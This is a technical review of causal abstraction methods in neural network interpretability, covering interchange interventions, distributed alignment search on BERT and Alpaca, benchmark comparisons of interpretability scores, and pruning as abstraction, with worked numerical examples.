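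Later papers treat a match as the test of a true explanation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to train a network until the swaps succeed, on the view that having a causal structure just means satisfying the right what-if statements. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) says researchers are "licensed to claim" that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network if the algorithm's causal mechanisms abstract the network's under a particular alignment.

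### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a network small enough to check by hand. The network performs a task called hierarchical equality, in which it must decide whether two pairs of things have the same relation within them, either "same" or "different". A pair of circles matches a pair of squares, and a circle with a square matches a star with a moon. Psychologists use versions of this task to study abstract thought. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do it with some help from symbols, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

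The obvious algorithm has two inner variables. If A₁ to A₄ are the inputs, each 0 or 1, then

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs x₁ to x₄, two inner layers of four units each, and an output Y. The first inner layer compares the members of each pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

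h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair is the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it differs, one of them is 1. The units h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The second inner layer and the output then compare the two results:

g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

g₃ = h₁ + h₂

g₄ = h₃ + h₄

Y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means the two relations are the same, and any output above 0 means they are different. Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as 0.99 instead of -0.99, but this must be a misprint, because with plus signs the network would give 1.98, or "different", whenever both pairs differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues include the minus signs in their formula for a larger version of the network.

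To match the algorithm to the network, a researcher groups h₁ and h₂ under B₁, and h₃ and h₄ under B₂. Each B is 1 if the two units in its group are equal and 0 otherwise. The units g₁ to g₄ belong to no group. The table shows what happens when the researcher runs the network on the base input (1, 0, 1, 0) and replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values from a source input.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Y | Meaning |
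|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | same |
| Source (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from this source | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| Source (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from this source | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |

The algorithm predicts the results of both swaps. On the base, B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so C is 1. Either source changes B₁ to 1, which no longer equals B₂, so C becomes 0, or "different". The second source is a better test because the base and the source both give "same", and only their combination gives "different". The first source gives "different" on its own, so the swap would also give "different" if h₁ and h₂ simply carried the final answer.

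A few more calculations show that the match is exact. The rest of the network depends on the first inner layer only through the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 or 1 for any input of zeros and ones, so it is still 0 or 1 after any swap. Y is 0 if the sums are equal and 0.01 if they are not, as the algorithm requires. The larger version compares three shapes, each encoded by two numbers, and has 81 possible inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked it by computer, including all 531,441 ways of choosing a base and two sources.

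The algorithm has seven variables, while the network has thirteen. It leaves out the second inner layer and does not represent which member of an unequal pair is larger, which the network encodes by activating h₁ or h₂. In these respects it is a lossy compression of the network, but it preserves the effect of changing B₁ or B₂.

### An equally short program that does not match

For inputs of zeros and ones, the two relations are the same exactly when the number of ones is even. A program can therefore do the task by going through the inputs from left to right:

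R₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

R₂ = 1 if R₁ = A₃, otherwise 0

C = 1 if R₂ = A₄, otherwise 0

R₂ is 1 when the first three inputs contain an odd number of ones. This program tracks running parity, meaning whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. It uses the same operation as the first program, the same number of times. It also gives the same output for all 16 input combinations, so neither behaviour nor length is a reason to prefer one program over the other.

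The network's first inner layer doesn't contain R₂. On the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the four units h₁ to h₄ are all 0, but R₂ is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. No map can assign different values to identical activations. The later units don't contain R₂ either, because the network computes them from this layer alone. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make the general point that an alignment fails if one set of activations would need two different high-level values.

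Swaps lead to the same conclusion. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source is (0, 0, 1, 1), changing R₂ from 0 to 1 in the running-parity program changes the answer to "different". In the network, swapping any part of the first inner layer between these inputs changes nothing. Whether a researcher locates R₂ in h₁ and h₂, in h₃ and h₄, or in the whole layer, the network's answer matches the program's for exactly half of the 256 combinations of base and source, which is no better than chance. The first program matches the network on all 256 for each of its two inner variables.

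A defender of compression could reply that a good description should cover the network's activations as well as its outputs. That would favour the first program here, because B₂ records whether h₃ and h₄ are equal and R₂ does not. But short, accurate descriptions of activations can also mislead. On these inputs, g₃ is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it doesn't, so a probe could read B₁ from it perfectly. This could lead someone to conclude that the network stores B₁ in g₃. However, swapping g₃ alone gives the predicted answer for only 62.5% of the combinations, and most of those successes are swaps that leave g₃ unchanged. Among the swaps that change it, only a quarter succeed, because g₁ and g₂ still carry the old comparison.

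The defender could go further and ask for a short description of what the network does under every intervention. That would identify the right program. However, the data would then consist of answers to what-if questions, so compressing the network would already require matching its causes.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say interpretability research must avoid "just-so" stories, meaning accounts "completely divorced from the internal workings of the model". The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales, such as how the leopard got its spots, which match how the animals look but not how they came to look that way. The running-parity program would be such a story about this network. Its outputs match the network's on every input of zeros and ones, so no further test on those inputs could refute it. Claims about which units hold which of the program's variables can be refuted, and every such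 claim about the first inner layer fails.

The match is also useful for controlling the network. Someone who wants the network to treat an unequal first pair as equal can set h₁ and h₂ to 0 and predict the output for any second pair. The running-parity program offers no such control, because no part of the network can be set to match a change in R₂.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition tests a proposed high-level model but does not specify which variables the model should have. The seven-variable algorithm matches the network, but so do the network itself, with all thirteen variables, and a trivial model that only states the rule about an even number of ones. Choosing the shortest would select the trivial one. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Beckers and Halpern add that whether a difference is inessential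 is to some extent "in the eye of the beholder" and may depend on the application.

The result also depends on which interventions are allowed. No input of zeros and ones makes h₁ and h₂ both 1, but a researcher could set them both to 1 directly. They would then be equal, so the rule for reading B₁ would give "same". If the second pair is also the same, the algorithm predicts "same", but the network outputs 0.02, which means "different". The algorithm still matches the network only because the definition lets a map leave out some activations, and the map for B₁ has to leave out this combination. Interchange interventions avoid the problem by using only values that real inputs produce.

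The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. On the input (0, 0.01, 0, 2.5), both pairs differ, so the answer should be "same". The network outputs about 0.005, which means "different", because the difference within the second pair is much larger than within the first. The algorithm is therefore an exact account of the network for zeros and ones but not for arbitrary numbers. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise warn that their examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions, and conclude that modellers need to choose the set of interventions carefully.

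Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no consensus about which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents constructive abstraction as a guarantee that each high-level rule is a "faithful rendering" of the network's own mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull distinguish two things this could mean. Ordinary constructive abstraction compares how whole models respond to interventions. Their stronger version also requires each rule in the high-level model to correspond to a particular arrangement of low-level rules. They leave open how often typical examples meet this stronger condition.

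The maps from network to algorithm allow the most freedom. In the hand-made network, B₁ has its own two units. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a network trained on the same task had no such separate groups of units and that the algorithm appeared only after they rotated the activation space, as in the adder whose x + y was spread over two activations. Researchers therefore have a computer learn an alignment map, then apply the definition to the re-expressed network. But each kind of map they allow gives an algorithm more ways to match. The running-parity program fails in the first inner layer under any map, because that layer has lost the information the program needs. Lost information can't rule out an algorithm when a network keeps all the information about its inputs, and for such networks Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem by Sutter and colleagues that unrestricted maps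 can make almost any algorithm fit.

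## How matching variables are found in trained networks

The hand-made equality network has two units for each high-level variable because someone chose its weights that way. Training seldom produces such a layout. In the adder that spreads x + y over two activations, for example, rotating the activations by any angle and undoing the rotation in the output weights leaves the outputs exactly the same. x + y has an activation to itself at only a few angles, and training does not favour them because it adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. In a network that applies a non-linear function to each activation separately, such a rotation would change the outputs, and single activations are then somewhat more likely to mean something on their own.

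*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* traces the idea of distributed representations to 1986, when Paul Smolensky and others argued that one neuron can play a part in several concepts and one concept can involve many neurons. Smolensky suggested looking at combinations of neurons instead of at each neuron separately.

Most researchers who do this rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts along directions in activation space. If it is right, a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with suitable fixed weights, gives the concept's value, as 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ gives x + y in the adder. *Arithmetic in the Wild* calls such a value a linear feature. A concept with many possible values may need several directions, which together form a subspace. The hypothesis is plausible because a layer usually starts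 by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can read a linear feature in one step. But the hypothesis is not guaranteed to hold, and Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store the sequence in a non-linear form.

### Swapping whole vectors in BERT

In the first interchange experiments, in 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues swapped all of BERT's activations at a given layer and word at once, rather than looking for directions. Their sentence pairs combined several logical words, as in "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The high-level model was a tree that compares the two sentences word by word, then phrase by phrase, and finally as wholes. The researchers tested one variable of the tree at a time, such as the relation between the two sentences'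 grammatical objects.

For each variable, they chose places where BERT might store it, mainly above the words of the relevant phrases. They took 1,000 examples that the network got right and ran the swap for all one million ordered pairs. Then they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. Testing 14 variables across 11 layers took 154 rounds of experiments, averaging just over an hour each.

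For almost every variable, BERT matched the tree on a substantial share of the examples. The simpler network, an LSTM, matched it on far fewer. The best match for the relation between the objects was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. Probes could predict this relation from nearly every place the researchers examined, but swaps had the right effect at only a few.

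This way of searching has two weaknesses. If one vector holds two variables, swapping the whole vector changes both. Trying every part of a vector is impossible, since BERT's 768 activations for each word form 2⁷⁶⁸ possible subsets, and a variable like the adder's x + y would not show up in any of them anyway.

### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, replaces this trial and error with training. It works like this:

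1. Choose a high-level model, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that the variable may take up.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the layer's activations for both.
3. Rotate both sets of activations. At first the rotation is random.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
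6. Compare the output with the one the high-level model gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.
7. Repeat with many pairs, then fix the rotation and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

If b and s are the activations for the base and the source, and the variable takes up a single direction a of length 1, steps 3 to 5 amount to

new activations = b + ((s − b) · a) a

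The part in brackets is the distance between the source and the base along a. For the adder's first pair of inputs, this distance is 6, and the formula gives the same new activations as rotating the axes.

Step 6 uses gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks. It calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each adjustable number, then changes them all a little in the direction that reduces it. Here the adjustable numbers are the entries of the rotation R, and the training objective is

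minimise over R: the sum, over all training pairs, of error(network's output after the swap, high-level model's output after the swap)

For networks that output probabilities, the error is usually log(1/P), where P is the probability the network gives to the predicted answer. IIA would be a poor guide for this kind of training because it stays the same until one of the network's answers changes.

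In the adder, a single angle specifies the rotation. The table shows the output for the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6) at each angle between the first axis and the h₁ axis.

| Angle | Output after swapping the first coordinate |
|---|---|
| 0° | 5.76 |
| 30° | 8.29 |
| 53.1° | 12 |
| 60° | 13.03 |
| 90° | 15.24 |

If the search starts at 30°, the output is too low and a larger angle raises it, so training increases the angle until the output reaches 12, at 53.1°. One pair isn't enough to determine the angle, because 124.7° also gives 12. For a second pair, with (1, 3, 5) as the base and the same source, the high-level model predicts 14. The network outputs 14 at 53.1° but 12.2 at 124.7°.

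### Where grouping neurons failed

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced DAS in 2023 and tested it on a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data.

In a version with 16 activations per layer, the researchers first assigned the two equalities to separate groups of neighbouring activations in the first layer. The best grouping reached an IIA of 60%, where chance is about 50%. DAS reached 100% with eight rotated coordinates for each equality. IIA fell to 73% when the researchers replaced the learned rotation with the closest assignment to individual activations. Each score is the best of three runs on the pairs used to train the rotation. The scores show that a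 suitable rotation exists, but are weaker evidence of how well it would work on new pairs.

The researchers then tested whether the coordinates for the first equality stored the two objects, leaving a later layer to compare them. They trained a second rotation to pick out the identity of the first object. It scored 51%, so the network seems to have stored the answer to the comparison without the objects.

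The same check gave a different result for BERT on the 2020 task, in which two sentences differ in one noun and "not" reverses the answer. DAS again reached 100%, in BERT's ninth layer, with 256 coordinates for the relation between the nouns and 256 for whether "not" was present. But a second rotation could separate the noun relation into the identities of the two nouns, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT apparently stored both nouns there and computed their relation later. The first test did not reveal this because swapping both nouns also swaps their relation. A perfect score for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed it at that point.

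### Comparing prices in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The task was to say yes if a price lay between two amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of the answers right without any training for it.

The researchers tested four high-level models, all of which always give the right answer. The first has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. The second adds one for whether the price is below the upper limit. The third finds the midpoint of the range and measures how far the price is from it. The fourth stores the whole range in one variable and passes it on.

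Suppose the base input is the question of whether $1 lies between $2 and $6, and the source input is whether $9 lies between $3 and $8. Both answers are no. But $9 is above its lower limit and $1 is below its upper limit, so if Alpaca checks the limits separately, copying the result of the lower-limit check from the source run into the base run should change the output to yes.

In the original version of DAS, researchers had to choose the number of coordinates by hand. The Alpaca study introduced Boundless DAS, which learns that number along with the rotation. Where the method succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the layer's 4,096 coordinates.

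| High-level model | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Checks both limits | 86% | about 50% |
| Measures the distance from the midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Stores the range as one value | 72% | about 60% |

A score of 70% is only 10 points better than the 60% that a random rotation gets. The two models that check limits score 36 to 40 points above their baseline, while the others score 10 to 12 points above theirs. The results of the checks appeared around the tenth of Alpaca's 32 layers, shortly after the price, and later reached the final word position, where Alpaca gives its answer. The rotations kept working when the researchers changed the range, added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

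### What researchers have located since

Studies of this kind used different tasks and scores, which made their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presented a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two parts measures how well different methods locate given variables in four language models, using only inputs that the model answers correctly.

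For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark's high-level model first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, some source inputs differ from the base input in both the option letters and the position of the correct answer. Suppose the base's options are labeled A to D, and the source's correct answer is its second option, labeled P. Copying the position variable from the source into the base should make the network answer B, the base's second letter, while copying the letter variable should make it answer P.

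The table gives IIA at the best layer of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. "Selected activations" are individual activations that a training procedure picked out. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

| Variable | DAS | Selected activations | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
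|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer (questions about colours) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Position of the answer (questions about colours) | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Position of the answer (school science) | 84% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Language of a city | 70% | 64% | 57% | 57% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% |

The letter of the answer is easy to find because the network must represent it at some point before output, and swapping everything at that point swaps the letter too. The letter's position is a better test, and DAS does much better than the other methods at finding it on the questions about colours. The results for cities are less convincing. Half of those swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a method that never changed anything would score around 50%. Compared with that baseline, Llama's continent variable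 is fairly easy to locate, but its country variable can hardly be separated from the rest.

DAS gave the best results overall. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual activations, even though sparse autoencoders are designed to find meaningful units. Mueller and colleagues don't find the success of DAS surprising, because it is the only method they tested that uses the high-level model to build its features, while the others can only select from existing ones.

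DAS also helped separate two signals in GPT-2 small when the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". One signal is the name of the person who gives the apple, and the other is where that name first appears. In two-digit addition, however, no method produced convincing evidence of a variable for the carried 1, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did not find convincing evidence in four-digit problems either.

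Later in 2025, a competition based on the benchmark produced higher scores. One team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the best score for locating the variable for a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%. But Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that a more flexible map might learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network.

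By 2026, researchers were using DAS on many other questions. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C" and located a variable for "A and B" almost perfectly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that differences in number and in unit both influence a model's comparison of two quantities. A related method, *Model Alignment Search*, can transfer a running count of items from one network to another that was trained separately.

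Several studies look for grammatical variables. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) tests for a single direction that records whether a sentence contains a word like "what" that stands in for a missing phrase. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies one-dimensional swaps to multilingual models. It measures the rise in the probability of the source's answer relative to the fall in the probability of the base's answer, so its scores aren't comparable with IIA.

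### What a high score allows researchers to claim

According to *Interpretability at Scale*, written by the method's developers, an IIA of 100% shows that researchers have found a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. This follows from the definition of constructive abstraction, applied to the rotated activations, and holds for the inputs and swaps that the score covers. An IIA of 90% means that the high-level model correctly predicts the results of 90% of those swaps, but the score alone doesn't show which ones. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) is less precise, taking a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

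A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the search may have settled on a poor rotation, the network may encode the variable non-linearly, or the right high-level model may be one that nobody thought of. The network's mistakes also tend to lower the score if the high-level model always answers correctly. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the high-level model that checks both limits still scored 71%, so Alpaca may go through the same steps even when its answer is wrong.

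The search changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed, so a success depends on both the network and the rotation. A rotation can't add information that the layer has lost, but a search over enough directions may find one that has the desired effect by accident. The rotation for one layer of Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, which gives the search many chances to find such a direction.

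Researchers can check a match by replacing either the rotation or the network and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. When the Alpaca study replaced a learned rotation with a random one, IIA at one of the best places fell from 83% to 53%. When it trained rotations on a LLaMA network with random weights, the best reached 69%, hardly more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. That rotation scored 0% on changed instructions and inputs, whereas the rotations trained on the real Alpaca kept working. The original DAS study also tried random networks on hierarchical equality. The search found nothing usable in small ones, but IIA rose once the layer had far more activations than the input had numbers. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of grammar, uses a different control, a second intervention trained on the same sentences with the labels flipped.

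Matching variables can also be found without training for successful swaps. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) starts with a hypothesis about how a network combines symbols with their positions, fits a model of the activations based on that hypothesis, and then uses the model to edit the activations. In networks that manipulate sequences of letters, these edits had the predicted effect almost every time.

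## Tests that compare length-based and causal criteria

Researchers rarely know which algorithm a trained network follows. When they don't, they can't tell which of two conflicting ways of scoring explanations is right. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore used ten simulated systems with well-established explanations. They deliberately broke the match between each system and its explanation, then checked which of more than thirty scores could tell the valid explanations from the broken ones.

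### Ten systems with agreed explanations

Each system has a detailed simulation, a simple model that explains it, and a mapping between the two that the researchers made by hand. The table describes six of the ten systems.

| System | Detailed simulation | Agreed explanation | One way they broke the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | The ideal gas law | Use the wrong power of temperature |
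| Predators and prey | Individual animals | The Lotka–Volterra equations | Make prey reproduce 1.5 times as fast in the equations |
| Genes in a fly embryo | Gene activity in six cells | A signal from one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Map the rule to cells that are not neighbours |
| Adding circuit | Single wires | Two-bit addition with carrying | Replace "exclusive or" with "or" |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors | The processor's instruction set | Jam one bit of a register at 0 |
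| Small transformer | Weights compiled from a program | The program, which ranks three numbers | Reverse the ranks |

The other four are heat spreading in one dimension, heat spreading in two, a simple magnet and a transistor circuit.

The scores belong to four families. Observational scores compare the outputs of the system and the explanation on ordinary inputs. This family includes minimum description length, which adds a complexity penalty to the mismatch in outputs. Functional scores compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic scores concern what the internal states encode. One of them, the information bottleneck, favours explanations that keep only the input information that predicts the output. Another uses a file compressor to estimate how a small disturbance changes the complexity of the output. Causal scores compare the effects of interventions.

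Méloux and colleagues scaled all scores from 0 (no error) to 1. They wanted at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. The information-bottleneck scores were often high even for valid explanations, because they respond to details of the input distribution that are unrelated to causes. Several functional scores had the same problem, although the researchers say they used too few samples to judge one of them, the Sobol indices, fairly. Some other scores were seldom too high for valid explanations but were too low for many broken ones. The scores based on causal abstraction separated valid from broken explanations best and worked on the most systems.

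### Mistakes that ordinary runs cannot reveal

The researchers also built six small cases in which the mistake does not show up in the outputs on ordinary inputs. Two of them are mirror images. In both, a system takes an input x and computes an inner value m and an output y. The inner value is

m = 2x + 1

and the output is one of

y = 3x + 2

y = 1.5m + 0.5

The two formulas for y always agree in ordinary runs, since 1.5(2x + 1) + 0.5 = 3x + 2. In one case the system computes y from x and the mistaken explanation uses m, and in the other case these are reversed. The recorded values of x, m and y are identical in both cases, so a score that depends only on these values and the lengths of the formulas must rank the two formulas the same way in both. Unless it ties them, it ranks the wrong formula higher in one case. Intervening on m distinguishes the cases. If x is 1, then m is 3 and y is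 5. Setting m to 7 leaves y at 5 if the system computes y from x, and raises it to 11 if the system computes y from m.

No observational, functional or information-theoretic score handled all six cases. The table gives the results for IIA and the researchers' own score, causal abstraction error (CAE), with and without a test of unmapped variables (the parts the explanation leaves out).

| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without the test | CAE with the test |
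|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Leaves out a backup route to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives a wrong inner value and compensates for it later | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Computes y from m when the system uses x | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Is wrong only for an inner value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
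| Computes y from x when the system uses m | Missed | Detected | Detected |

IIA misses the omitted resource and the backup route because the swaps never change the parts that the explanation leaves out. It misses the wrong inner value because the system and the explanation each receive their own value of m from the source input. The system computes m = 2x and adds 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x, takes two-thirds of it and adds 3. If the source input is 6, the swap puts 12 into the system and 18 into the explanation, and both output 15. CAE would put the same number into both. But it is debatable whether this explanation is wrong, because it would be exact if the mapping multiplied the system's m by 1.5.

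The last two results for IIA don't match its usual definition. Under that definition, swapping m between x = 1 and x = 3 changes the system's output to 11 but leaves the explanation's output at 5, so IIA should detect the mistake in the last row. It should miss the mistake about a value that no input produces, because swaps use only values from real runs. These results therefore seem to depend on how the benchmark implements IIA. Even if both were reversed, IIA would still detect only two of the six mistakes.

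### Causal abstraction error

CAE is the average disagreement between the explanation and the system over many random interventions:

CAE = average of D(explanation's result, system's result translated by the mapping)

D is any measure of difference, such as the squared difference between two numbers. In the top-down version, each intervention works like this:

1. Choose one or more variables of the explanation at random, and random values for them.
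2. Set the matching parts of the system to a state that translates to those values.
3. In some runs, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random values.
4. Run both models and compare the results.

In the bottom-up version, researchers choose the system's values first and translate them upwards. Both versions use the average error because it is easier to estimate from samples than the worst-case error.

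Step 3 is the test of unmapped variables. An explanation that leaves a variable out implies that the variable doesn't matter, so overwriting it should change nothing. In the backup-route case, the explanation is that the output y copies m, and it leaves out two variables, a and b. All four are either 0 or 1. The system actually computes

y = m OR (a XOR b)

where a XOR b is 1 if a and b differ. In ordinary runs they don't differ, so y always equals m, even if a researcher sets m by hand. If the researcher sets m, a and b at random, the explanation is wrong a quarter of the time, namely when m is 0 and a and b differ.

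This matters because explanations of neural networks usually leave out most of the network. But the test can also reject a correct explanation. In the network that compares two pairs, the units g₁ to g₄ belong to no variable of the algorithm, but they carry the results of the comparisons to the output. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0), setting g₁ to 1 changes the network's answer from "same" to "different", so the test rejects the algorithm even though it matches the network exactly. Whoever applies the test has to decide which unmapped parts are irrelevant and which only pass on the effects of mapped ones. Méloux and colleagues decided this by hand, marking the wires inside their circuits as internal and exempting them from the test.

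As a result, the test had nothing to disturb in most of the benchmark. At most two of the ten systems had any unmapped variables, and the paper's appendices are inconsistent about one of those two. The evidence that causal scores need this test comes mainly from the omitted resource and the backup route, both of which the researchers designed to require it. The logic behind the test is still sound, because a test that never disturbs a part of a system cannot show that the part is irrelevant.

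### How many interventions it takes

For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell a valid explanation from a broken one almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulation is noisy.

The number of interventions needed to detect a faulty explanation depends mostly on how rarely it fails. The researchers compiled transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 numbers, and paired them with an explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest. In a list of ten, this happens a tenth of the time. Detecting the mistake with 95% reliability took about 2.5 interventions per item in the list, or 25 for a list of ten. An explanation that fails on one input in a thousand would pass 30 random tests 97% of the time, and would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of failing at least once.

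Being shorter does not in itself lower a law's CAE. In a thin gas, the ideal gas law had errors of 0.02 to 0.04, and the van der Waals equation, which adds two constants to correct for the size and attraction of the particles, had errors of 0.01 to 0.05. The shorter law had the lower error in two of the three set-ups. As the gas became denser, the shorter law's error rose steadily, while the longer equation stayed accurate at first and then failed too. Preferring the shorter law in a thin gas because it is simpler therefore needs a justification other than CAE.

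The benchmark shows that fitting outputs with a short model is not enough to identify causes. It is weaker evidence about other uses of length, such as surprise accounting, which counts facts about the inside of a circuit and was not included. Méloux and colleagues also designed the test cases and the score that did best on them, and suggest that future versions include systems from other researchers and blind evaluations.

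It is also unknown whether the ranking of scores carries over to large trained networks, because the only neural network in the benchmark is a small transformer that a compiler produced from a known program. For a trained network, researchers have to find the mapping as well as test it. CAE tests only the mapping it is given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated mapping could pass without explaining anything.

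### Removing units from a trained network

Engineers often prune trained networks, removing units that contribute little so the networks run faster. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, points out that pruning and causal abstraction can use the same operation, replacing a unit with a constant or a linear function of the remaining units.

The adder with two activations is a simple example. Its output is −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂. If the three inputs are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, h₁ averages 2.2. Replacing h₁ with 2.2 gives

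output = 1.4h₂ − 0.44

which is typically off by about 0.7. The best linear replacement, h₁ ≈ 0.29h₂ − 1.34, gives

output ≈ 1.34h₂ + 0.27

and is slightly more accurate. In both cases the smaller network needs no trace of h₁.

An engineer would ask whether the smaller network still does the task. A researcher looking for an abstraction would treat the smaller network as the high-level model and its remaining units as the variables. The researcher would then ask whether swapping those units' values between inputs leads to the same answer in both networks, which IIA measures. The table compares the two measures for networks in which Asiaee replaced units with constants and did no further training.

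| Network | Units kept | Correct answers | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic task | 32 of 64 | 100% | 93% |
| Logic task | 16 of 64 | 99% | 81% |
| Handwritten digits | 384 of 512 | 98% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 of 512 | 98% | 78% |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 48 of 64 | 67% | 63% |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 32 of 64 | 53% | 37% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because accuracy depends on the true answers and IIA on the original network's answers. But cutting the digit network from 384 units to 256 barely changed its accuracy, while its IIA fell by 17 points. A likely reason is that each swap replaced about half of the remaining units' values with values from a second image. The networks then had to classify a mixture of two digits. The two best answers for a mixture may be nearly tied, so removing units can change which one comes out ahead.

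Asiaee proves a bound that fits this explanation. A network gives each possible answer a number, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest one. Let D be the average squared difference between the two networks' logits after a swap, added up over all answers, and suppose the original network's top answer always leads by at least γ. Then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²

If D is 1 and the lead is at least 10, IIA is at least 96%. If the lead can be as small as 2, the lower bound is 0%, which any IIA satisfies.

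Accuracy was even less informative when Asiaee trained the pruned networks further. He pruned one layer of a small image transformer by six methods, keeping a quarter, half or three-quarters of the layer's units. After ten more rounds of training, every version scored between 84.5% and 85.3%, compared with 84.6% for the original. The best version had lost three-quarters of the layer's units, chosen at random. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence of which units the original network relied on.

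Another experiment used networks that compute the same function with different weights. If h₁ in the adder is multiplied by ten and its output weight changes from −0.2 to −0.02, every output stays the same. One pruning method removes the units that vary least. Before the change, it removes h₁, whose variance is 11.2, compared with 13.5 for h₂. After the change, the variance of h₁ is 1,122, so the method removes h₂, on which the output mostly depends. Asiaee's preferred score multiplies the variance by the square of the output weight, which gives 0.45 for h₁ both before and after the change, and 26.5 for h₂. When the units of an image classifier were rescaled at random, the variance method's choices overlapped by 35%, about as much as two random choices would. The units chosen by Asiaee's score were the same every time.

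Causal measures can also disagree with one another. When Asiaee kept only 64 units of the digit network, linear replacements raised IIA by about five points and accuracy by about six compared with constants. But they made the probabilities of all the answers after a swap less like the original network's. In a network that classifies colour photographs, linear replacements gave a lower IIA than removing units at random.

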